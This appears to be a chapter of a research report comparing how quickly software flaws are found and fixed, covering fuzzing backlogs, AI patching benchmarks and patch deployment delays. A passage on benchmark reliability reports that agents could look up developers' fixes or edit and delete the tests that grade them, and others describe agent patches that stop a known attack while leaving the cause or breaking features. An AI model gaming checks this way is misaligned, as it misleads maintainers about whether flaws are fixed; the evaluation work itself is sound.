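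Ding and Le Goues collected 23,907 bug reports on 316 projects from May 2016 to October 2020. The typical bug had been in the code for five days when OSS-Fuzz found it. Half of the bugs that developers fixed were repaired within 5.3 days, and 90% within the 90-day deadline. An earlier estimate that Ding and Le Goues cite put the median time from a vulnerability's introduction to its repair at 438 days. Fuzzing seems to have greatly shortened the time attackers have to exploit new mistakes in well-tested code.

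The 90% figure leaves out the 5,148 bugs (22%) that had no confirmed fix. Counting them, developers fixed about 71% of bugs within 90 days. The bugs without a confirmed fix had been open for a median of 437 days, and nearly all their reports had become public when the deadline passed.

Even among the fixed bugs, some took far longer than the median of 5.3 days. Ding and Le Goues describe the fix times as exponentially distributed. An exponential distribution with that median would leave almost none of the 18,759 fixed bugs open after 90 days, but about 1,800 of them took longer. When Yun and colleagues fitted their model to OSS-Fuzz data, they also found that long delays were much more common than in an ordinary queue.

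The backlog was less dangerous than its size suggests. More than half of the unfixed bugs were flaky, meaning the same input did not reliably cause the failure. Some of these were probably not mistakes in the software, for example when a test ran out of time because the machine was busy. Developers left only 12% of the other bugs unfixed. They also fixed some of the most dangerous bugs faster than usual. When a program wrote outside its memory block, which may let an attacker run their own code, the median fix took 2.8 days.

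The deadline's effect is hard to determine. Most fixes came so early that 90 days can't have been a pressing limit, and Ding and Le Goues had no comparison group without a deadline. The effect of money is equally unclear. From 2017, Google offered projects $1,000 for joining and up to $20,000 for a thorough integration, but these rewards paid for setting up good tests, not for each repair. The study doesn't compare projects that received rewards with those that didn't.

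OSS-Fuzz also finds bugs unevenly over time. *What Happens When We Fuzz?* (2023) summarises earlier research which found that the yield of new bugs fell over time in the six projects examined. In many of the larger OSS-Fuzz projects, long quiet periods alternated with short bursts of new bugs. Ding and Le Goues warn that such a burst can overwhelm developers who could handle the same number of reports spread over a year.

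### The Linux kernel's backlog

Linux developers had a harder time. Syzkaller, a fuzzer for operating-system kernels, appeared in 2015. It generates sequences of requests to the kernel, using human-written descriptions of what each request expects. In 2017 Google began running it continuously through a system named syzbot, which emails bug reports to the kernel's public mailing lists and immediately posts them on a public website, so anyone can read about a bug before a patch exists.

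The backlog grew quickly. Vyukov (2018), in *syzbot*, counted more than 300 unfixed bugs in November 2018. Ruohonen and Rindell (2019), in *Empirical Notes on the Interaction Between Continuous Kernel Fuzzing and Development*, found 708 open crash reports in June 2019. *syzbot update and open problems* (Vyukov, 2019) shows that the total had reached 758 by September 2019 because, over two years, syzbot had reported about three bugs a day and developers had fixed about two.

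Two later counts come from *Syzbot* (Nogikh, 2023), a talk by a Google engineer who worked on the system, and from a dataset of fixed bugs in *SoK: From Crash to Patch* (Bai, She and colleagues, 2026).

| Date | Reported | Fixed | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | not given | 1,344 | 708 |
| September 2019 | 2,281 | 1,523 | 758 |
| November 2023 | about 6,000 | over 4,800 | not given |
| 2026 | not given | 6,946 | at least 364 |

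If these counts are comparable, developers fixed a little over two bugs a day between 2019 and 2023 and continued at about that rate until 2026, while new reports fell from about three a day to 2.4. The backlog therefore seems to have grown more slowly because syzbot reported fewer bugs, not because developers fixed them much faster. The open total for 2026 may be incomplete, and syzbot now closes some old reports automatically, so the lower total doesn't prove that developers caught up.

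The repair times are consistent with a large initial shock followed by a steadier period. Bai and colleagues measured the time from a bug's first crash to its confirmed fix. The median was 471 days for 2017 and 291 days for 2018, when the new fuzzer was exposing long-standing kernel bugs. From 2019, the yearly median stayed between 15 and 25 days for six years. Over the whole period the median was 35 days, but 13% of the fixed bugs took more than a year and the slowest took 7.5 years.

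The initial shock was hard to see at the time. In June 2019, Ruohonen and Rindell calculated a median repair time of 38 days. Their figure could include only bugs that developers had already fixed, while the open ones had been waiting for a median of 136 days. The definitions differ slightly, but much of the contrast probably comes from slow repairs that weren't finished yet. Early figures on how quickly people fix flaws found by AI could look too good for the same reason.

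Bai and colleagues also measured how long each stage took for 3,371 bugs. On average, 51% of the time passed before anyone posted a first patch. Revising the patch took 4%, and review and acceptance took 11%. The remaining 35% was syzbot's delay in confirming that the crash had stopped. The typical patch changed five lines in one file, so typing it can't have taken long, but people first had to notice the report, find time for it and understand the cause. In about a tenth of cases, the fix belonged outside the directory where the kernel crashed, and those bugs took a median of 55 days, compared with 33 for the rest.

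### What kernel developers complained about

Some maintainers came to see syzbot as a source of work nobody had asked them to do. In a July 2019 message, Ts'o, who maintains one of the kernel's main file systems, objected that developers had to sort useful reports from noise and close reports of bugs they had already fixed. He said he would treat syzbot's messages as reports, not bugs, until that changed.

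Kernel developers discussed the large number of reports at a meeting that September, which LWN covered in *Leading items* (2019). Christoph Hellwig said every syzbot report he had seen described a real bug, yet he spent 95% of his time on bugs reported by users. Dave Miller, the networking maintainer, expected reports to slow once developers had dealt with most of the strange cases, and the later counts suggest he was partly right.

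The disagreement continued in July 2026. In *Re: Policy regarding linux-next only changes* (Tso, 2026), Ts'o wrote that most of the syzbot bugs he saw required either administrator rights or a maliciously corrupted disk image. Neither he nor the people who controlled his budget considered such attacks important. He would accept good patches if somebody paid for the work, but would not do it in his own time.

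Ts'o's reasoning is sensible if he can tell which bugs are harmless, but that is difficult from a crash report alone. About a quarter of the reports that Bai and colleagues studied showed a mild symptom, such as a warning or a hang. For roughly one in nine of those, the fix changed code that matters for memory safety. The bug behind one warning was a check against the wrong memory buffer. Ts'o asked for a better way to separate important reports from the rest, and said he was too busy to go through them all.

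Supplying a patch did not always help either. Tetsuo Handa, a developer who writes fixes for syzbot bugs, complained in the same discussion that maintainers did not respond to his patches. AI-written patches would go to the same maintainers, and Bai and colleagues warn that generating more of them could worsen the bottleneck.

### Which reports got fixed

Bugs reported with a good reproducer, a small program that makes the crash happen again, tend to be fixed faster. Nogikh reported that developers addressed 14% of syzbot reports within 45 days when there was no reproducer, 19% when there was one, and 39% when syzbot had also identified the change that introduced the bug. Easy bugs are more likely to come with both kinds of information, so the information itself may explain only part of the difference. Still, the increase from 19% to 39% suggests that a finder should try to explain a bug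 as well as prove that it exists. The explanation also has to be right, and in 2019 syzbot correctly identified the responsible change only about half the time.

Removing duplicate reports saves work, but it can also hide bugs. By late 2023, syzbot had detected about 17,000 problems and sent only about 6,000 to the main mailing list. According to Google's documentation, while a report is open, syzbot adds every similar-looking crash to it. If two different bugs cause similar crashes, the second can stay hidden until developers have fixed the first and told syzbot which change fixed it, so a backlog can slow discovery as well as repair.

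Somebody also has to be responsible for each report. In June 2019 Eric Biggers, a kernel developer, sorted the open reports by hand, as he described in *Open syzbot reports by kernel subsystem*. A month later he sent the networking developers *Reminder*, a list of 99 possible bugs, one of which had gone 312 days without a reply (Biggers, 2019). He did this work in his spare time. Repair can be quick where responsibility is clear. The median repair time ranged from 6 to 212 days across different parts of the kernel, and Bai and colleagues found that the fast parts tended to have one responsive maintainer or bugs with self-contained fixes. Better organisation would not remove the whole difference, because fixes to the slowest part, which checks programs before the kernel runs them, have to meet an unusually strict standard.

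Companies funded bug finding more readily than bug fixing. *Squashing bugs!* (Abbott, 2019) reports a complaint that companies would not pay for sustained bug fixing because they wanted their kernel developers to work on new things. Jan Kara replied that Linux distributors do pay people to fix bugs, but mostly the ones that customers are likely to encounter. Google paid for syzbot's machines and, in 2019, also employed Ts'o. Even a company that pays to find bugs may not give its own developers enough time to fix them.

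OSS-Fuzz avoided several of these problems. Its projects had chosen to join and had written their own tests, and they received reports privately with the duplicates removed. Their typical repair took about five days, compared with five weeks for the kernel. Kernel bugs are harder to fix, and the two services measure time differently, so the way reports were organised can't explain the whole difference. Neither service offered automatic repair during the years that Ding and Le Goues studied, but projects still fixed most OSS-Fuzz bugs promptly. A tool that is much better at finding bugs than fixing them does not necessarily create a large backlog if skilled people are ready to do the repairs.

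### How far the comparison with AI goes

The fuzzing studies described here record when bugs appeared, when a fuzzer found them and when developers fixed them. None measured attacks, so they can't show whether the spread of fuzzing led to more break-ins or prevented some.

One case shows that attackers sometimes use bugs that fuzzers have found. Syzbot reported a flaw in Binder, the part of Android that lets apps communicate, in November 2017. Linux developers fixed it early in 2018, but the fix did not reach many Android phones. In October 2019 Google's Project Zero team disclosed that attackers were using the flaw. The attackers may have learned of it from the report or the patch, or found it themselves.

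Other fixes have not reached older versions of Linux. Vyukov counted more than 700 in 2018. In October 2023, version 5.15 had 421 open syzbot bugs, and 96 of them no longer existed in the newest kernel. Nogikh thought developers had probably fixed these 96 without copying the fixes to the older version. An attacker could look for such cases by comparing the two versions.

AI-discovered flaws could be more dangerous than a similar number of fuzzer bugs. Fuzzers mainly find failures that a machine can recognise, such as crashes. In the OSS-Fuzz data, 52% of bugs mainly threatened to make a program unavailable, and only 2% let it write outside a memory block. A missing permission check may never crash anything, so an ordinary fuzzer would not find it, but a model that reads the code can. An attacker must also build an exploit for any bug a fuzzer finds. Models can also build exploits, which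 shortens the time δ in Faghani's formula for the exposure window.

Fuzzing also spread slowly enough for people to adapt. AFL came out 23 years after the first Wisconsin paper. Even a running fuzzer took years to reach new parts of a program, because people had to describe how to test them. In 2019 syzbot's tests had reached only about 7% of the kernel's code. Bursey, Amiri Sani and Qian (2024), in *SyzRetrospector*, studied 559 bugs that syzbot found and calculated that they had existed for an average of 331 days before syzbot could find them. A new AI model can read any part of a program on the day of its release, so bug reports could arrive much more suddenly.

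Defenders ran the largest known fuzzing services, but attackers could afford to fuzz too. In 2023 syzbot tested the main Linux kernel with only about 150 to 200 virtual machines, which a well-funded attacker could easily have rented. Attackers don't publish their results, so outsiders don't know how much fuzzing they did. The defenders' clearer advantage was that they could test new code almost as soon as it appeared. Nogikh proposed fuzzing each change before it enters the kernel, partly to reduce the load on maintainers. At that stage the developer still remembers the change and no user is running it. AI models could check new code in the same way, but this would not clear the backlog of flaws in software that people already use.

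## Experiments on whether models repair as well as they detect

Unlike fuzzers, AI models can write patches as well as find flaws, and researchers have tested them on both skills since 2025. In one test, an AI agent (a model that can run programs and edit files on its own) repaired seven times as many flaws as it found, but in a large competition, automatic systems repaired fewer than they found. Most of the difference comes from how much the testers told the models about each flaw and how they decided whether a patch was correct.

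### How a repair benchmark works

A repair benchmark is a set of old flaws for which the testers have a correct fix. For each flaw, the model usually receives the faulty program, an input that triggers the flaw, the error report and the tools to rebuild the program. The testers withhold the developers' fix from the model. The model edits the code, and a script then rebuilds the program and checks the result.

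The easiest check is to repeat the attack. For the image library in the earlier example, that means opening the file with the false size again and seeing whether the program still crashes. A patch that rejected only that exact size would pass, so careful testers also try many variations of the file. They then run the project's own tests, which would expose a patch that stopped every image from opening.

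Those tests can miss subtler damage. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a patch for a real image library that removed the crash but gave pictures the wrong colours at their edges. Testers can catch such mistakes by comparing the patched program's output on ordinary files with that of a correctly repaired version. Finally, an expert can read the patch and judge whether it removes the cause of the flaw. Lbath and colleagues call a patch correct only if it removes the cause without breaking the software. They require it to stop the known attack and pass the tests, but don't consider that sufficient.

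A model can also pass a patching benchmark without working out a fix itself. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) surveyed 13 benchmarks and found none that fully restricted which files and network addresses an agent could reach. An agent that can run commands may find the developers' fix in the project's version history. In at least one benchmark, the agent can edit or delete the tests that determine whether it passes.

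### A patch that leaves the cause in place

*PatchBench* (Shen, Li et al., 2026) examines an AI agent's patch for mruby, a compact version of the programming language Ruby. A compiler translates a Ruby program into simple instructions, which a virtual machine then carries out. When a program calls a function with up to 14 values, the compiler puts each value in its own slot, but it passes 15 or more in a single list. The virtual machine counts the values to decide which arrangement to expect.

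The mistake was in the compiler. In one kind of assignment, two extra values are passed with the ordinary ones, so 13 ordinary values make 15 in total and the compiler should pack them into a list. A later line of code still checked for 14, so when there were exactly 13 ordinary values, the compiler left them unpacked. Because the total was 15, the virtual machine treated the first value as a list, and the program read memory outside the data it was supposed to use.

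The developers corrected the compiler. The agent instead added a check at the point in the virtual machine where the program had crashed. The check makes the machine stop if the first value is not a list. The known attack then failed, and the benchmark counted the flaw as fixed. But other parts of the virtual machine read their values in the same way without the check, so the same error still occurred through a different function. The check also passes if the first of the 13 values happens to be a list. The machine then unpacks that list as if it held all the values, and the program continues with the wrong data and reports no error.

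Agents tend to make this mistake because the crash report lists the functions running when the program crashed, but the cause may be elsewhere. SEC-bench, the benchmark that includes the mruby flaw, has 300 tasks, and in 92 of them the developers' fix was outside the functions in the crash report. In 64% of those 92, the agent edited a function from the report and still stopped the known attack.

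### Tests of both skills on the same flaws

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. In the final, seven teams' systems spent about 143 hours searching 53 software projects for flaws, with no human help. The organisers wrote most of the flaws by hand, so models were unlikely to have seen them in training. A correct patch earned up to six points and proof of a flaw up to two, so the teams had good reason to work on repair.

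DARPA reported that the systems together found 77% of the planted flaws and patched 61%, or about four in five of those they found. Zhang, Park and colleagues count 63 flaws in the scored part of the final. Their breakdown implies that the systems patched 43 of them, or 68%, so DARPA seems to have used a larger total.

The 16-point difference in DARPA's figures reflects the systems' design and engineering failures as well as their skill. Most of the systems wrote a patch only after building a working attack, so they could hardly patch more flaws than they found. A bug in one team's submission software lost the team most of its patch points. Another team's system allowed 30 minutes per flaw, and building the network tool Wireshark took most of that time. In the laboratory, simpler agents repaired nine flaws that no finalist patched.

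Other failures did reflect a lack of skill. Four flaws went unpatched because they sent a program into an endless loop, and a program that hangs gives little indication of where the mistake is. The systems also found 25 flaws that nobody had planted, but patched only 12.

The results of *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) seem to suggest the opposite. *BountyBench* tested agents on 40 flaws that had earned their finders a reward, drawn from 25 real systems. In the Detect task, an agent received the code and had to produce a working attack without any hint. In the Exploit and Patch tasks, it also received a description of the flaw. A patch counted as successful if it stopped a prepared attack and the system still passed its tests. Each agent had up to three attempts.

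| Agent | Detect | Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with o3 | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90% |
| Codex with o4-mini | 5% | 32.5% | 90% |
| Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5% | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Researchers' own agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5% | 67.5% | 60% |
| Researchers' own agent with o3 | 0% | 37.5% | 35% |

The software around a model can greatly affect how many flaws it repairs. OpenAI's o3 patched 90% of the flaws when run in Codex, the company's coding agent, but only 35% in the researchers' simpler agent, so a low repair score can reflect poor tools as well as a weak model. The models tested are from early 2025, so the scores themselves are mainly of historical interest.

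EVMbench, which OpenAI and two partners released in February 2026, tests agents on smart contracts, programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. It contains 120 flaws from 40 audited projects. In the original test, the best agent found 45.6% of the flaws. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) repeated the detection test with more agents, and the best, which used Claude Opus 4.6, found 47.5%.

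GPT-5.2 found at most 28.3% of the flaws in the repeat, but in the original test it scored 90.2% on patching when the testers told it which mechanism was broken. EVMbench concluded that finding flaws was the main bottleneck. Peng and colleagues accepted this conclusion for patching without retesting it. They checked detection on 22 real thefts that happened after the models' release. The best agent identified 65% of the flaws behind them, so its detection score did not depend on having seen the answers. Nobody ran the same check on the 90.2% for patching, which rests on automatic tests alone.

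A better experiment would have each model find, prove and patch the same flaws. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) built a test of all three skills from 920 old flaws in 139 projects. Its planned improvements include checking whether each project's tests run the code that the correct patch changes. If they don't, a patch could break that code and still pass the tests.

### Why repair can score higher than detection

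To find a flaw, a model has to search a whole program, sometimes millions of lines long, for a mistake that may not exist, whereas repairing a flaw that somebody has described often takes only a few changed lines in a known place. One BountyBench flaw, in Lunary, a platform for AI developers, let any user delete another organisation's projects. In the Detect task, an agent had to find the missing permission check by itself and then use one organisation's account to delete another's project. In the Patch task, one successful agent added a short condition to one line that limited deletion to projects in the user's own organisation.

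Information helps detection too. When Zhang, Ji and colleagues told their agents what type of mistake to look for, the total reward value of the flaws the agents found almost doubled, from $9,700 to $18,705.

The scoring rules widen the gap between the detection and patch scores. An agent got credit for detecting a flaw only if it built a working attack, and in most cases only if the flaw was already on the testers' list. A patch only had to stop one prepared attack and pass the tests. The detection scores therefore probably understate what the agents could find, and the patch scores probably overstate how often they repaired flaws correctly.

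A model working alone can repair only the flaws it finds. If it finds a share d of all the flaws, and correctly repairs a share r of those, its skill gap is

d − d × r = d × (1 − r)

With GPT-5.2's scores on EVMbench, the detection rate d is about 28% and the repair rate r is about 90%, so the gap is only 3 percentage points. The gap is small mainly because the model finds so few flaws. A model that found 90% of the flaws and correctly repaired 71% of them would have a gap of 26 points.

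The gap can widen even while repair improves. If a model finds 30% of flaws and correctly repairs 52% of those, 14% of all flaws are found but not fixed. If its successor finds 90% and correctly repairs 71% of those, that share rises to 26%, although the successor is better at both tasks.

The high patch scores in BountyBench and EVMbench therefore do not show that the skill gap is small. To show that, r would have to stay high for flaws that the model found without help, and under checks that reject wrong patches. Tests that measure only repair cannot meet the first condition, but the newest ones come much closer to meeting the second.

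### Scores on repair alone

The early repair benchmarks differ mainly in how strictly they check patches. SEC-bench only repeats the known attack. *PATCHEVAL* (2025) covers 1,000 published flaws, mostly in Python, Go and JavaScript, and tests both whether the flaw is gone and whether the program still works. AutoPatchBench, which Meta released in 2025 with 136 flaws from 46 projects, uses fuzzing to look for further attacks and compares the values inside individual functions with those in a correct repair. Shen and colleagues point out that this comparison may reject good patches, because two correct programs can calculate the same result in different ways.

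By 2026 agents had almost reached the maximum score on SEC-bench, with Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol passing 97.3% of the tasks. *ContraFix* (2026), a specialised repair system, reached 92% on 200 of them with GPT-5-mini, a small, older model. On another benchmark of published flaws that Lbath and colleagues cite, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol fixed 81 to 84%. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which anyone can download, fixed 80%, so open-weight models have nearly caught up on these easier checks.

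Some of this success may come from memory, since the flaws in SEC-bench and their fixes are public. Shen and colleagues built a measure of patch similarity that ignores superficial differences such as comments and error messages. By this measure, about 25% of the agents' patches were nearly identical to the developers'. This does not prove copying, since a simple flaw may have one obvious fix, but it makes high scores on old flaws harder to trust.

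Shen and colleagues designed PatchBench to remove both weaknesses. They moved 213 old flaws into newer versions of the same programs and rewrote the surrounding code, so that a model could not repeat a fix from memory. They chose only flaws whose correct fix was outside the functions in the crash report. To test each patch, they ran many related attacks against it, compared the program's output on ordinary inputs with the output of a correctly repaired version, and ran the project's tests.

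The table shows how many of the 213 tasks some of the agents passed as the checks became stricter. OpenHands is an open-source agent that works with models from different companies.

| Agent and model | Known attack fails | Related attacks also fail | Program also behaves correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 58.2% |
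| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 44.1% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 48.8% | 31.5% |

GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol stopped the known attack almost equally often, but the share of flaws repaired correctly was 16 percentage points higher for GPT-5.6 Sol. A benchmark that only repeats the attack would have shown almost none of that improvement.

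Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol produced 81 patches that stopped the known attack but failed a stricter check. In 41 of them, it had added a narrow check near the crash, as in the mruby case. Another agent deleted a whole feature of the network tool nDPI to get rid of a memory error, and others rejected valid inputs along with the dangerous ones. When Shen and colleagues raised the budget from $5 to $25 a task, Codex's score rose only from 59.2% to 61.5%.

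These scores probably understate how well models repair ordinary flaws. In every PatchBench task, the fix lies in code that doesn't appear in the crash report, which was true of only about 31% of tasks in SEC-bench. But the scores may be too high for flaws that a model notices while reading code, because every task came with a working attack and a precise error report, and those flaws may have neither.

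### The FLAWED study

*Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* reports the lowest scores of 2026. The acronym refers to patches that look like fixes but contain defects. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, of the password-manager company 1Password, tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious flaws in the Linux kernel, Google Chrome, the mail server Exim, the messaging software ActiveMQ, the Spring AI toolkit and Google's Gemini CLI. The flaws became public between March and May 2026, so the models were unlikely to have learned the fixes in training. Each official fix changed several files, functions or paths through the code.

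The models wrote a patch in one go, revised it with the help of a validator, or explored the code freely. The researchers combined each of these three modes with nine prompts. Some prompts gave accurate information about the flaw, and others were incomplete or wrong about its cause or how to fix it. Each of the two models made 20 attempts at each of the six flaws for every combination of mode and prompt, which produced 6,480 patches. The researchers excluded 400 attempts in which a model seemed to have looked up the official fix.

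1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that 26.0% of the LLMs' patches fixed the flaw without damaging anything else. Another 20.1% fixed it but changed unrelated behaviour, for example by rejecting valid inputs. The remaining 53.9% left the flaw in place, added a new one or did both. The company revised these results in October.

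The share of clean fixes fell from 31% when the model had only correct guidance to 15% when the guidance was wrong. A model that misunderstands a flaw it has found may mislead itself in the same way when it writes the patch. Repair scores based on accurate descriptions could therefore overstate how well a model fixes flaws it finds alone.

More than a third of the patches that fixed a flaw were also fragile. Spring AI, for example, passed users' text to a component that could run it as code. A correct fix would have replaced the component with a restricted one, but both models often tried to neutralise particular characters in the text instead, so an attack written without those characters might still work. If fragility was as common among the clean fixes as among the others, fewer than about 17% of all attempts were both clean and robust.

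The 26% is not a general success rate for AI repair, because the researchers deliberately chose flaws with complicated fixes and success varied widely from one flaw to the next. Thousands of patches are strong evidence about the six flaws tested, but weak evidence about the thousands of others that models find. Going from no successes to all successes on just one of the six would have raised the average by 17 percentage points. The criterion was also demanding, because a patch had to close every known route of attack and change nothing else. Some prompts contained deliberate errors, and critics told 1Password after publication that its default settings and cost limits might have held the models back.

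The grading is also somewhat uncertain. Two AI models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, graded all the patches, and the researchers averaged their verdicts and looked for disagreements that needed human review. On a different set of fixes that Lbath and colleagues cite, an AI judge agreed with a careful human reader in 85% of cases. Errors of that size could move the 26% substantially in either direction, but they are unlikely to raise it to the 67% that the researchers had expected to exceed.

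### Automatic checks and expert readers

The flaws from the AI Cyber Challenge allow the most direct comparison between automatic checks and human experts. Zhang, Park and colleagues gave the attack and the error report for each of the 63 flaws to two agents, Claude Code and MultiRetrieval, a simple agent from the winning team. Security experts then read the patches that passed the automatic checks. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) repeated the test that February with ten combinations of agent and model, and the team read all 630 patches by hand.

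| Agent | Passed automatic checks | Judged correct by experts |
|---|---|---|
| MultiRetrieval, 2025 | 57 of 63 (90%) | 31 (49%) |
| Claude Code, 2025 | 53 of 63 (84%) | 33 (52%) |
| Best combination, early 2026 | about 56 of 63 (89%) | about 45 (71%) |

Almost all the progress was in correctness. The share of patches that passed the automatic checks barely changed, while the share that experts accepted rose by about 19 percentage points. The real improvement may be larger, because the 2025 agents had three runs at each flaw and the later ones had only one. The experts disagreed about only four of the 145 wrong patches in the 2026 test, which suggests that they applied a fairly clear standard.

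Team Atlanta sorted those wrong patches by type, and some had more than one fault. The most common fault, with 55 cases, was changing the program's normal behaviour. In 38 cases the patch treated the symptom, and in 28 it added a check that was too weak. Some agents trusted a length that the attacker had supplied. Others patched a flaw in the logging tool Log4j by restricting remote lookups to certain kinds, when the safe fix was to disable them.

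Better checking can remove some of these errors. When Team Atlanta had several agents patch the same flaw and another agent choose the best patch, the result was usually at least as good as the best single agent's, and three candidates were enough. In the competition itself, the teams with the most accurate patches tended to test them against several attacks, fuzz the patched program or have a model review the patch. Even so, 16 to 21% of the patches from the two highest-scoring systems were wrong.

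PatchBench's strict check compares the patched program with a correct repair, so nobody can fully reproduce it for a newly found flaw, which has no correct repair yet. A developer can compare the patched program with the faulty one, but a repair should change some behaviour, so somebody has to decide which differences are intended. When Shen and colleagues read the Codex patches that had passed the strict check, they found that 7.1% still left part of the cause in place, which lowers Codex's score from 59% to about 55%.

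### How large the skill gap is and whether it is closing

By mid-2026, the best publicly available agents could almost always stop a known attack when they had a crash report. They repaired the flaw correctly in about 55 to 70% of cases, but in 26 to 31% of cases for the six complicated flaws in the FLAWED study. *After Cheap Discovery* cited success rates of over 80%, which are realistic for patches that stop the attack and pass the tests, but too high for patches an expert would accept.

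Findings are more reliable than patches. Independent firms assessed 1,752 findings by Claude Mythos Preview and confirmed 90.6% of them, according to Lbath and colleagues. Among patches that had passed automatic checks, about 80% were correct for the best agent in Team Atlanta's test and about 57% for Codex on PatchBench. These rates are roughly 10 to 35 percentage points lower than the rate for findings, but they come from different models working on different flaws, so the difference is only a rough guide to the size of the skill gap.

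People also make mistakes in repairs. In one study that Lbath and colleagues cite, about 7% of 4,080 security fixes failed to remove the flaw completely. On PatchBench, 16% of the Codex patches that stopped the known attack failed against a related one. PatchBench cases are harder than average, so the best agents may not be far behind human developers at removing a flaw completely. The agents seem to do worse at preserving everything else the program does.

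The same models seem to find flaws before they can reliably fix them, but the delay is shorter than the worst scores suggest. Unaided patching of real software followed unaided discovery by only four months, and on the challenge flaws the share without a correct patch fell from 48% to 29% in less than a year. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the newer models, which Lbath and colleagues used in their own research, would probably score higher than the models in these tests. OpenAI's repair service for selected partners has had to withdraw only 0.53% of its fixes, although users have no reason to withdraw a patch if they don't notice that it leaves the cause in place.

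Part of the gap may last because fixes are harder to verify than flaws. One working attack proves that a flaw is real, and a computer can run it in seconds. A correct patch has to stop every attack on the flaw and preserve every legitimate use of the program, which no finite set of tests can prove. Anthropic told 1Password that models now generate patches faster than anyone can verify them, and recommended that experts who know the software remain the final reviewers. Even if 80% of the patches that pass the tests are correct, a maintainer has to read all of them to find the wrong ones.

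## How long fixes take to be written and installed

A correct patch protects a machine only after the vendor releases it and the machine's owner installs it. Different people usually control these two steps, so the delays have different causes and researchers measure them separately. Most measurements predate the 2026 surge in flaws found by AI, so they show how quickly vendors and owners worked when they had fewer flaws to handle.

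### How long vendors take to release a fix

Project Zero, a Google team that searches widely used software for serious flaws, publishes its report on a flaw after 90 days if the vendor hasn't released a fix (Project Zero, 2019). If the vendor releases a fix sooner, the team publishes the details 30 days after its release, so that users have time to install it.

In 2021 vendors took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws that Project Zero reported, down from about 80 days three years earlier, according to Schoen (2022), a member of the team. Only one flaw missed its deadline that year, although 14% needed a 14-day grace period. If those flaws took about 97 days each, the rest took about 45 on average. This average leaves out flaws that still have no fix, but that probably makes little difference because so few were late.

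Some vendors fixed flaws much faster than others between 2019 and 2021. Security Affairs' *Organizations are addressing zero-day vulnerabilities more quickly, says Google* lists Linux, Mozilla and Google as the fastest, and Oracle, Microsoft and Samsung as the slowest. Flaws in the two main phone systems took almost equally long to fix, averaging 70 days for Apple's iOS and 72 for Android.

Microsoft and Samsung have plenty of money and programmers, so something other than the difficulty of writing patches must account for part of the delay. Schoen attributes the differences to how the product is designed, how its developers work, how often they ship updates and how they handle security reports. Releasing fixes only once a month, for example, delays a finished patch by about 15 days on average.

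The improvement Project Zero saw did not extend to all vendors. In the Zero Day Initiative's records, the median time from report to fix stayed above three months throughout. Almost two-thirds of Project Zero's reports went to Microsoft, Apple and Google, which deal with the team constantly and know that it will publish on time. The Zero Day Initiative's sample probably includes a larger share of less practised vendors. Fuzzer-found bugs in OSS-Fuzz had a median fix time of about five days, which suggests that open-source projects can be quicker than either group when reports arrive in a usable form.

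### Fixes that do not reach the released version

Dates like these can make a flaw look fixed when users still have it. Most open-source projects keep a development version, which programmers change every day, and one or more released versions that people run. A programmer normally fixes a flaw in the development version first. Somebody then has to copy the fix into each released version the project still supports, which developers call backporting.

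If nobody copies the fix to older releases, the project has a backport gap. Suppose the maintainers of the image library from the earlier example had fixed the development version on 29 May but forgotten the release the hospital uses. The hospital could install every update on the day it appeared and still have the flaw. An attacker could find the flaw by comparing the public histories of the two versions, because only one would include the security fix.

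Roi Nisimi, a researcher at the security firm Orca, searched for such cases automatically. In an interview with Bressers (2026), *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, he said he had found thousands, some in well-known projects. The maintainers had usually known they were fixing a security flaw. In many cases their note on the change even cited the security advisory's number, which made the most serious gaps easy to find.

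Nisimi blames the way small projects work. Only the maintainers know which old versions they still support, so backporting is largely manual. Some had set up a label meant to trigger an automatic backport, but they never applied it, or it did not work. His count is rough and comes from a conversation, and he did not say how many of the gaps an attacker could exploit. But his explanation is plausible, and syzbot's records suggest that older versions of the Linux kernel have had the same problem.

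Fixes are also delayed when they pass from one organisation to another. A phone contains code from chip makers and open-source projects, and the phone's manufacturer has to add their fixes to its own software before customers can install them. In a blog post quoted by CyberScoop, Project Zero calls this delay the upstream gap and reports that it significantly lengthens the life of a flaw. The Binder flaw that attackers used against Android phones was one example. Because of this gap, Project Zero publishes two dates for the flaws it reported in 2025: the date of the fix and the first date on which it knows a user's device had the fix.

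### How long owners take to install it

The best-known figures on installation come from the annual Data Breach Investigations Report by the US telecommunications company Verizon. The 2026 edition draws on more than 13,000 organisations and covers flaws in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, which lists flaws that attackers have already used and that owners have most reason to fix. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* gives the main results.

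| Measure | Previous year | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of KEV flaws that organisations fixed fully | 38% | 26% |
| Median time to full patching | 32 days | 43 days |
| KEV flaws facing the median organisation | 11 | 16 |

All three figures got worse, but organisations did not necessarily do less work. Both 38% of 11 and 26% of 16 come to about four flaws. Multiplying an overall share by a median gives only a rough estimate, but it suggests that a typical organisation fixed about as many flaws as before while the number it needed to fix grew by almost half. In the queueing models, this corresponds to a higher arrival rate with unchanged repair capacity.

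AI had little to do with this. As CPO Magazine points out, Verizon's data cover November 2024 through October 2025, ending about five months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Owners were already falling behind, so they had little spare capacity when the number of patches jumped in 2026. The data cannot show how much further behind they have fallen since.

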